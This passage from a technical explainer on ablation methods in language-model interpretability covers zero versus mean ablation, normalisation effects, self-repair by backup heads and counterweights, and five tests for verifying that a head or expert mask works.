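On GSM8K, the unaltered model scores 78.5%. Mean ablation does almost 90% as much damage as zero ablation, and the difference of 4.3 points is smaller than either standard deviation. The search used zero ablation, so it could have favoured heads whose removal disrupts the model because their average output is missing. But mean ablation keeps that average and still does most of the damage, so most of the damage comes from losing the part of the output that varies with the input.

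A small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, which its author posted on a forum in 2026, used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the residual stream into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. One feature in layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zeroing head 3 in that layer lowered the feature's activation by 57%, so the head seemed to drive the feature, but mean ablation of the same head raised the activation by 7%.

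The author's explanation is that this head never output exact zeros in training, so the model responded unpredictably. That may be part of it, but the split into μ and δ(x) offers a simpler account that doesn't require later layers to behave strangely. A feature could have a value of 10 on a typical prompt, with head 3 always contributing about 6 and the rest of the model 4. Zeroing the head would lower the value by 60%, while mean ablation would leave it at 10.

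Zeroing a head in Gemma 2 also rescales the other heads' contributions, as in the earlier two-head example. Mean ablation probably changes the scale less.

The result doesn't show that the apparent link between head and feature has disappeared, as the forum author concluded, because the averages came from the same repetition prompts as the test. If head 3 signals "this phrase has occurred before" on all of those prompts, the signal is part of the average and mean ablation keeps it. If a feature responds linearly to the head's output and the average covers the same prompts and positions as the measurement, mean ablation can't change the feature's average, because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. Averaging over ordinary text would be a better test. If the feature then fell sharply, head 3 would be carrying something specific to repetition.

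This may also explain why the mathematics heads behaved differently. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work found one of their top heads attending mostly to the first number in a sum and another mostly to the second. The numbers change from problem to problem, so these heads carry nearly all deviation, which both methods remove.

The forum result also covers only one model and one layer. The qualitative result held for three training runs of the autoencoder, but the percentages come from a single run. The code sample in the post tries to select one head from the output of the whole attention module, where the heads are already mixed. As printed, it should fail with an error, so the percentages presumably came from different code.

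Some heads in Llama-3.1-8B might show the reverse of the mathematics result. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal" heads that hurt performance on many tasks when zeroed. One of them, head 31 in the first layer, attends overwhelmingly to the marker that begins every text, and zeroing it lowers coding scores by 47.0 points. In the first layer, that marker has the same value vector in every text, so the head must add nearly the same vector each time it attends there. Its output would then stay close to its mean, and mean ablation would hardly change the model. This is a guess, because the paper compares zero and mean ablation only for the mathematics heads.

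### Normalisation and the final logits

Before a model converts the residual stream into logits, it divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length (with LayerNorm, after subtracting the mean). Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S' and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the effect on the correct token's logit when nothing else responds:

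change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in the head's direct effect

A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to this logit when that output goes straight to the end of the model. If the original logit is 15, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S' is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The measured loss is less than half of the direct effect, even without any compensation from later components.

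Part of this apparent repair depends on what the researcher measures. If the correct answer originally has a logit of 15 and the closest wrong answer has 14, the correct answer leads by 1. After the ablation, the logits are 14.79 and 14.28, so the lead is 0.51. Without the rescaling, it would have been 0.50. Normalisation raised both logits but restored almost none of the lead, which determines how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other.

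Rushing and Nanda tested the rescaling on a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Among the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest, S/S' was above 1 for 90.66% with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting it. They recommend either freezing the normalisation factor at its original value or avoiding zero ablation.

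The size of the effect is hard to determine. Rushing and Nanda write in their discussion that normalisation explains up to about 30% of self-repair on average. But they calculated this figure by dividing the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. They also set negative percentages to zero and capped the rest at 100%. If normalisation repaired 50% of the effect on one token and worsened it by 50% on another, this method would give an average of 25% instead of 0. They treat the number as a rough indication.

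Ahmad and colleagues find a much smaller role for renormalisation, which explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in their experiments. They measure the gap between the logits of "true" and "false" words, where a shared change of scale matters less than for a single logit. They also change one or two neurons instead of a whole head, which probably reduces the norm of the residual stream less.

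### Later layers compensate

Compensation also comes from components that compute something new. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete plays. They measured each layer's importance both by its direct effect on the predicted token's logit and by the drop in that logit when they ablated the layer.

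For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct effect alone. One would expect the opposite, since ablation removes the direct effect and may also break things downstream. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 with its output on 15 other prompts in turn made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some later feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with missing components.

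Rushing and Nanda extended this to single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. They define self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is turned off and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of models from several families showed self-repair. The repair was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

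Much of this compensation came from a few neurons in the final feed-forward layer. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But different neurons compensated on different text. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Most of these neurons had been counteracting the head's output, not replacing it after the head was removed. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Zeroing the head removes the 1.0, but it also removes the neuron's −0.7, because the neuron no longer has that output to respond to. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, as if the model had repaired 70% of the damage. The head's importance is 1.0 if the claim is about what the head writes,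 and 0.3 if it is about how much the model's answer depends on the head.

### Backup heads and counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this compensation directly, again using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. In GPT-2 small, three "name-mover" heads help write the name to the output. Removing all three changes the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

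Ablating heads one at a time would therefore make both groups look minor. To find the backups, Gong and colleagues score each head u twice, once in the original model and once after removing a chosen set S:

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present

This score ranks a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best method that uses only the original model reaches 67%. When S is replaced with three other heads whose loss does similar damage, the 94% drops to about 40%, slightly worse than chance. The backups evidently respond to the loss of the original heads in S, not to damage in general.

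Gong and colleagues also removed the name-movers while holding the selected heads at their original outputs, and the correct name's lead fell sharply. This is good evidence that changes in those heads' outputs sustained the behaviour. Freezing the normalisation factor made the backups stand out more, so the result did not depend on normalisation.

These results are a problem for the regression that Bair and colleagues used, which assumes that the damage from removing several heads is roughly the sum of the damage from removing each one. The method still found heads with large effects, but a head that matters only when another is missing would show little effect in such a regression, so the top five may not include every head involved in mathematics.

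Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation usually isn't switched on at all. They vary the strength λ of a neuron's signal and measure how much each later component r contributes to the verdict. Over the natural range, from +1 to −1, the contribution follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A component with a negative slope γ_r is a counterweight, because it pushes against the signal, and harder as the signal grows. With own_r = 0.2 and γ_r = −0.5, it contributes −0.3 in the unaltered model and +0.2 once the signal is at the neutral point. An ordinary ablation gives only those two values, so the component appears to have switched from harming the answer to supporting it. Measurements at intermediate doses show that its contribution stays on a single line throughout.

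In four chat models, 68 of the 81 later components that the signal could reach had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, with R² values between 0.65 and 0.91 (1 would be perfect). Ahmad and colleagues had picked the components because they write words related to truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may be different elsewhere. The relationship stops being linear at stronger doses, which zero ablation can easily reach.

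The two accounts can both fit the same component. For example, a component with own_r = 0.5 and γ_r = −0.5 contributes nothing in the unaltered model and 0.5 when the signal is gone. It would look dormant to Gong and colleagues and still follow the straight line. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues find that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach in the name-completion circuit fit the line, all seven as counterweights.

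*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds both kinds of response in Pythia-410M when it removes, one by one, ten heads that retrieve earlier text. As more heads are removed, the net contribution of the backup heads rises, and heads that normally suppress copying suppress it less. By the tenth removal, almost none of that suppression is left, so this source of compensation is nearly used up. The amount of compensation could therefore differ considerably between a mask over two heads and a mask over ten.

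The paper also tests how the loss reaches the backup heads. It removes the retrieval heads' direct contribution only from the input of selected later heads, not everywhere in the model. The backup heads then barely respond, or respond slightly in the opposite direction. Their response to a full ablation must therefore depend on changes elsewhere in the model, so inspecting only the direct connection between two heads would miss it.

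### Keeping the original attention weights

Later heads can also attend to different tokens, because they compute their queries and keys from the altered stream. Pattern-preserving ablation prevents this. The researcher runs the model once without a mask and saves every head's attention weights, then runs it again with the chosen head zeroed and makes the later heads use the saved weights. The later heads still receive altered values, but they weight each position as they did in the unmasked run.

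Suppose a later head gives weight 0.9 to a name, whose value is 5, and weight 0.1 to the first token, whose value is 1. The head outputs 4.6. Zeroing an earlier head lowers the name's value to 4 and also shifts the later head's weights to 0.3 on the name and 0.7 on the first token.

| Run | Weights | Later head's output |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 |
| Earlier head zeroed | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 |
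| Earlier head zeroed, original weights kept | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 |

The ordinary ablation lowers the output by 2.7. Of this drop, 0.9 comes from the lower value and 1.8 from the shift in the later head's attention.

The researchers who introduced the method found that it gave results similar to ordinary ablation. This suggests that changes in attention weights mattered little overall in their models, though helpful and harmful shifts could also have cancelled out. The result gives no information about the neurons that Rushing and Nanda studied, because the feed-forward layers and the normalisation can still respond.

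Keeping the original attention weights can also hide a head's contribution. Some heads matter because they affect where a later head attends. In a text where "Potter" follows "Harry", one head can record at "Potter" that the previous word was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, a later head uses that record to find "Potter" and copy it. If a researcher zeroes the first head but keeps the saved attention weights, the later head still attends to "Potter", so the first head appears to do nothing.

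## Tests that show what a mask removed

Code with a faulty mask often still runs and produces plausible results, so task accuracy can't show whether the mask worked. Comparing a few tensors at the layer where the mask acts is much more informative. Each of the five tests below needs only a short prompt or a small batch.

| Test | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An empty mask reproduces the original logits | Code that changes the model just by being attached, such as a custom attention function that loses the causal mask | A hook that never runs, and any fault that both runs share |
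| 2. A non-empty mask changes the target tensor | An ignored argument, or a hook that matches no module | A hook on the wrong side of W_O |
| 3. Only the requested slice changes | Wrong token positions, or a mask that covers only the first prompt in a batch | A hook on the wrong side of W_O, or a slice that belongs to a different head |
| 4. The layer's output changes by minus the component's direct contribution | A hook on the wrong side of W_O, accidental renormalisation, or a substitute expert | A wrong index, if the mask and the test both use it |
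| 5. Removing the hook restores the original logits | Leftover hooks and permanently edited weights | A baseline that was already faulty |

### Running the first three tests

For the empty mask, the researcher attaches the hook but sets it to suppress nothing. The hook then multiplies activations by 1, which is exact, so the logits should normally match those from a run without the hook bit for bit if both runs use the same batch and attention implementation.

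If the implementations differ, some rounding error is normal. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives typical limits for comparing the library's models with Hugging Face's. In 32-bit precision with eager attention, the largest difference is usually below 0.00005, and 0.0001 or more is suspicious. The limit is 0.0005 with SDPA and 0.01 in 16-bit bfloat16. To check whether a difference comes from rounding, the guide recommends repeating the comparison in 64-bit precision, which shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves a bug's effect about the same size.

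Mixture-of-experts models need more care because a tiny rounding error can change which expert the router selects. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns that this can greatly amplify small errors in the final logits. Comparing the selected experts as well as the logits helps tell a changed selection from a faulty mask.

An empty-mask test can't reveal a fault that is present with and without the hook. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes code for OLMo-3 that left an attention weight unfilled, so different prompts produced identical activations at the last position. An empty-mask test would have passed on this model. Checking that different prompts give different activations exposed the fault, and the project now requires this check in every probing run.

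Test 2 should compare activations rather than answers, because even a correct mask may barely affect the answer. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) zeroed experts in OLMoE after the router had selected them. In the layers they tested up to layer 9, removing seven of a token's eight experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats.

They also found that zeroing a single expert moved the layer's output by an average distance of 0.0041 in the first layer and 0.1697 in the last. A fixed threshold chosen for the last layer could therefore reject a correct mask in the first.

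The test prompt also has to contain tokens that the router sends to the expert. If OLMoE's router spread its tokens evenly and independently, a ten-token prompt would miss a given expert about 26% of the time. In those cases, a working mask would appear to do nothing.

If a hook edits a tensor in place and the test has saved only a reference to it, the "before" and "after" versions will be identical, so the test should save a copy.

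In test 3, every number in the requested slice should have the replacement value, for every prompt and position the mask is meant to cover, and every other number should be unchanged. The test should determine which numbers belong to the head independently of the mask. If it copies the mask's indices, a mask with the wrong head length will pass.

One way to check which numbers in the input to W_O belong to a head is to alter that head's query weights and see which numbers change. In most models, only that head's numbers should change. The earlier model has 128 numbers per head, but the mask assumes 80. The mask's second group of 80 query channels therefore covers parts of two real heads, so altering the weights for that group changes 256 numbers instead of 80.

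### Comparing the change with the contribution

Test 4 checks whether the mask performed subtraction. Let y be the output of W_O, or of the module that adds up the routed experts, and let c be the direct contribution, calculated separately from the unmasked run. A correct mask gives

y_masked − y_unmasked = −c

where c = z_h W_O^h for a head and c = g_i E_i(x) for an expert. The relative error is

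ε = ‖y_masked − y_unmasked + c‖ / ‖c‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the mask works, ε is zero apart from rounding, and if the mask does nothing, ε is 1. The small examples from earlier sections give these values:

| What the mask did | ε |
|---|---|
| Subtracted the direct contribution | 0 |
| Zeroed an expert's weight before renormalisation | 0.50 |
| Excluded an expert at the router | 0.78 |
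| Never ran | 1 |
| Zeroed the slice for "head 1" after W_O | 1.22 |

In the last case, the head contributes (1, 2, 1, 2), but the mask changes the output by (−2, −5, 0, 0). Their sum is (−1, −3, 1, 2), which is longer than the contribution. By this measure, the misplaced hook is further from a correct ablation than a hook that never runs.

In pseudocode, the test for a head with d numbers is

```
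z  = copy of the input to W_O, unmasked run
y0 = output of W_O, unmasked run
y1 = output of W_O, with head h masked
s  = slice(h*d, (h+1)*d)
c  = z[..., s] @ W_O[s, :]      # the head's rows of W_O
assert norm(y1 - y0 + c) < tol * norm(c)
```

and the test for an expert is

```
x  = copy of the input to the experts, unmasked run
g  = routing weight of expert i per token (0 if not selected)
y0 = summed output of the experts, unmasked run
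y1 = the same output, with expert i masked
c  = g * expert_i(x)
assert norm(y1 - y0 + c) < tol * norm(c)
assert y1 matches y0 wherever g == 0
```

The expert test deliberately fails if the expert received no tokens, because both sides of the inequality are then zero.

It's best to run these tests in 32-bit precision or higher, because a bfloat16 number can be off by about 0.4%. If a component supplies only 1% of the layer's output, the rounding error could be up to 40% as large as the component's contribution.

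Test 4 can't show that a slice belongs to the right head. W_O is linear, so the equation holds for any group of input numbers, including 48 from one head and 32 from another. This is why test 3 needs independently chosen indices.

In OLMo-2 and Gemma-2, y has to be the output of W_O before the normalisation that follows. A mask over several layers is simplest to test one layer at a time, because ablations in earlier layers change what later heads would have contributed.

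The expected change is different for other interventions. Mean ablation should change the output by (μ_h − z_h) W_O^h, where μ_h is the head's average output. For an excluded expert or a blocked token, the researcher can recompute the layer's output with the new routing or attention weights and compare it with the layer's output in the masked run.

Engmann and colleagues measured the distance ‖y_unmasked − y_masked‖, which they call the gap norm. It should equal the length of g_i E_i(x), so it is a convenient first check. The full equation is a stricter test, because two different vectors can have the same length.

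### Restoring the model, and testing the tests

For test 5, the baseline should come from a newly loaded model. Otherwise, an ablation hook left over from earlier work could affect both runs, and the test would still pass. Zeroing an expert's stored weights fails this test unless the code restores them. In TransformerLens, `remove_all_hook_fns()` leaves permanent hooks in place unless the user sets `including_permanent=True`.

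Huang's code includes several such tests, which run on a small GPT-2 configuration before the experiment. They check that the correct pre-hook zeroes the requested head's slice of the input to c_proj and leaves the other channels unchanged. They also check that removing the hook restores the output exactly. In GPT-2, c_proj is linear, so zeroing the right slice of its input implies the equation in test 4.

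Another of Huang's tests runs the misplaced hook and confirms that it changes the logits without changing the input to c_proj. A change in the logits therefore isn't enough to validate a mask.

Including a deliberately broken mask in the tests is generally a good idea. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends running interpretability methods on null baselines and checking that their results get worse. A mask test should likewise fail when the researcher shifts the head index by one or moves the hook to the wrong module.

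A metric can help uncover a bug without being a good test for it. *Human Interventions as Labels* reports another bug, in which weight preprocessing had changed the values in the residual stream, while the sparse dictionary used to analyse them expected the original values. A reconstruction error of 8.65 prompted an audit that found the mismatch. After the fix, the error was still 8.58 because the metric didn't suit the data, so a test based on it could not have distinguished the broken version from the corrected one.

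### Counting selections of masked experts

Sharma and colleagues test exclusion at the router by counting how often the router selects a masked expert. They require this count to be zero (`masked_selection_hits_total == 0`) before drawing any conclusions about output quality.

A working mask should reduce the count of masked-expert selections to zero. If the mask covers 102 of 256 experts and the router selects eight per token, evenly spread routing without the mask would select those 102 about 3.2 times per token in each layer, so a mask that failed to run would give a very large count. The counter should also run once without the mask, since a broken counter could report zero too.

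If the count of expert runs covers every token and masked layer, a count of zero proves that the listed experts didn't run. The list itself could still be wrong, because the mask and the counter could both use the same incorrect expert numbers. A count of zero also can't rule out side effects, because other experts run in place of the masked ones and change what later layers receive.

The mask that covered 30% of the experts in every layer passed the check but made 150 of 300 translations fail. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the failed outputs were valid programs that solved a slightly different problem. In others, the model mixed reasoning text into the code.

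A mask that zeroes an expert's weight after selection needs test 4 instead, because the router still selects that expert.

### Testing the inference with other heads

Once the mask works, the next step is to test whether the selected heads matter more than others. The five heads that Huang selected on the copying task had an average effect of 0.412 nats on the held-out prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.353 to 0.474.

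Huang compared this average with two control distributions, each made from 1,000 draws of five heads:

| Heads | Average effect (nats) | 5th to 95th percentile of draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The layer-matched draws replace the three selected heads in layer 0 with three unselected heads from that layer, and do the same for the single selected heads in layers 1 and 11. Matching by layer matters because masking almost any head in an early layer might do more damage than masking one elsewhere.

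None of the draws reached 0.412. The p-value is therefore (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 1), or about 0.001, the lowest value possible with 1,000 draws.

The p-value makes this result look more impressive than it is. The selected heads had the largest effects on the discovery prompts, and the ranking of all 144 heads hardly changed on the held-out prompts, so the top five were almost certain to beat random sets. The controls show that the selection wasn't noise, but a misplaced hook that produced equally stable scores would probably pass them too.

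The controls also reuse the single-head scores, so the experiment never masks five heads together. It therefore can't reveal backup heads that compensate when one head is missing.

### Is the effect specific to the task?

Heads that the model needs for everything would also beat random heads on copying. Huang therefore tested the selected heads on small addition problems and defined specificity as

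specificity = average effect on copying − average effect on arithmetic

The mask did 0.139 nats more damage to copying than to arithmetic, compared with an average difference of 0.011 nats for random sets (p = 0.078). Since the damage to copying was 0.412 nats, the damage to arithmetic, an unrelated task, was 0.273 nats, or about two-thirds as large.

Huang then ran a larger version with 500 examples per task, having committed to reporting the outcome. Specificity fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the selected heads still clearly beat both types of control on copying. On DistilGPT2, specificity was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

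The GPT-2 results don't prove that the heads are unspecific, but they give little reason to call them copying heads. Arithmetic is a fairly weak control because GPT-2 small can't do it. The correct answers had an average log-probability of −7.44, or a probability of about 0.06%. A further drop could reflect a change in how the model predicts numbers in general. A task the model can do would make the comparison easier to interpret.

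Stronger controls would also match the amount of general damage. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) studied whether models can report changes to their own activations. He set out to compare each change with a random one that disrupts later computation equally. Matching only the size of the changes doesn't guarantee equal disruption, because a small change in one direction can do more harm than a large change in another.

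For heads, the equivalent would be a control set that raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. Good matches can be hard to find. Ferrara achieved them in only one of eight models, overshot in a second, and used random changes of a fixed size in the other six.

Restoring a behaviour also tests specificity, since general damage is unlikely to bring back a correct answer. Elhelo and colleagues replaced the subject of a question with placeholder tokens, so the model could no longer tell which country the question was about. They then copied in the selected heads' and neurons' activations from the original question. On held-out wordings, this recovered 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy for the official-language facts in OLMo-2-7B.

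### Floors and ceilings

A specificity test can't detect damage to a control task if the model's score on that task is already as low as possible. GPT-2 small answered 0.0% of Huang's arithmetic problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. If Huang had used accuracy to measure specificity, any heads whose ablation reduced copying accuracy would have looked perfectly specific to copying, even if they were equally important for arithmetic.

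Copying accuracy was 99.5%. It could fall a long way, but moderate damage may not lower it. The correct word's average log-probability was −0.83, or a probability of about 44%. A drop of 0.412 nats would reduce this to about 29%. If every other word stayed below 29%, the correct word would still rank first and accuracy wouldn't change.

Log-probability reflects both kinds of change, so Huang used it to choose and test the heads. But the model must be able to do the task at baseline. Otherwise, as with arithmetic, the score can change without showing how the mask affected a skill.

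### What existing tools check

Several libraries automate parts of this work. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, presents a library that gives Hugging Face models uniform module names and runs four checks when it loads one. They check that

- module outputs have the expected shapes
- attention weights sum to one
- interventions change the output
- skipping layers doesn't let information flow from later tokens to earlier ones

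These checks detected a problem on the day it appeared. Starting with version 4.54 of Transformers, the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a tensor instead of a tuple. Dumas reports that this change caused silent errors in many interpretability experiments.

nnterp's checks mainly test whether the library can find and edit the right modules. They don't validate a mask over a single head. A researcher could repeat the misplaced hook by zeroing a 64-channel slice of nnterp's attention output for GPT-2, and every check would still pass. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness.

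The attention checks run only if the user enables access to the attention weights, which also makes the model use eager attention. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* warns that a model might transform these weights again before using them, and shows how to print the code around the hook. nnterp also warns users if their version of Transformers or NNsight, the package it builds on, is untested. They can then run the tests with `python -m nnterp run_tests`.

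TransformerLens has a larger test suite. It compares the output of each wrapped model with that of the original Hugging Face model (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). This is similar to the empty-mask test because it checks that wrapping the model hasn't changed it.

The `benchmark_hook_functionality` benchmark comes closer to testing an ablation. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module*, it can compare ablation effects in the new TransformerBridge with those in the older HookedTransformer, with a default tolerance of 0.002. Agreement suggests that a hook does the same thing in both implementations, but it doesn't show that a user's own function selects the right head.

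Other benchmarks are much looser, so a passing result is hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark produced it. `benchmark_forward_hooks` has a default tolerance of 0.5, which the documentation describes as the fraction of mismatches allowed. The checks in `transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_structure` cover only whether hooks exist, run and have compatible shapes. In GPT-2, the input and output of W_O have the same shape, so a shape check can't distinguish them.

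### What a paper should report

Someone repeating an ablation needs enough detail to rebuild the mask without guessing:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Module | The full module name, the type of hook, and the layers and token positions it covers |
| Side of the projection | Whether the mask acts before or after W_O, or before or after expert selection |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean with its reference dataset, or another value |
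| Renormalisation | Whether the remaining attention or routing weights are rescaled, and at what point |
| Attention implementation | Eager, SDPA or another, in both the baseline and the masked run |
| Library versions | Transformers, PyTorch and any hook library, with the model revision |

One sentence can cover both the location and the replacement value, as in Elhelo and colleagues' description of their head mask.

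Papers that use TransformerLens should also say whether they enabled compatibility mode and folded the value biases. For expert ablations, it helps to say whether shared experts kept running. Papers should also state the numerical precision, because rounding can change the routing.

Huang used Transformers 4.57.3 and PyTorch 2.8.0, and recorded the random seeds, model revisions and file hashes. Rerunning each of the three configurations reproduced the saved results byte for byte, apart from the timestamp.

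Sharma and colleagues list PyTorch 2.10.0 and Transformers 5.8.0.dev0. The Transformers number refers to a development version, whose code can change without a new number, so an exact reproduction would also need the commit hash.
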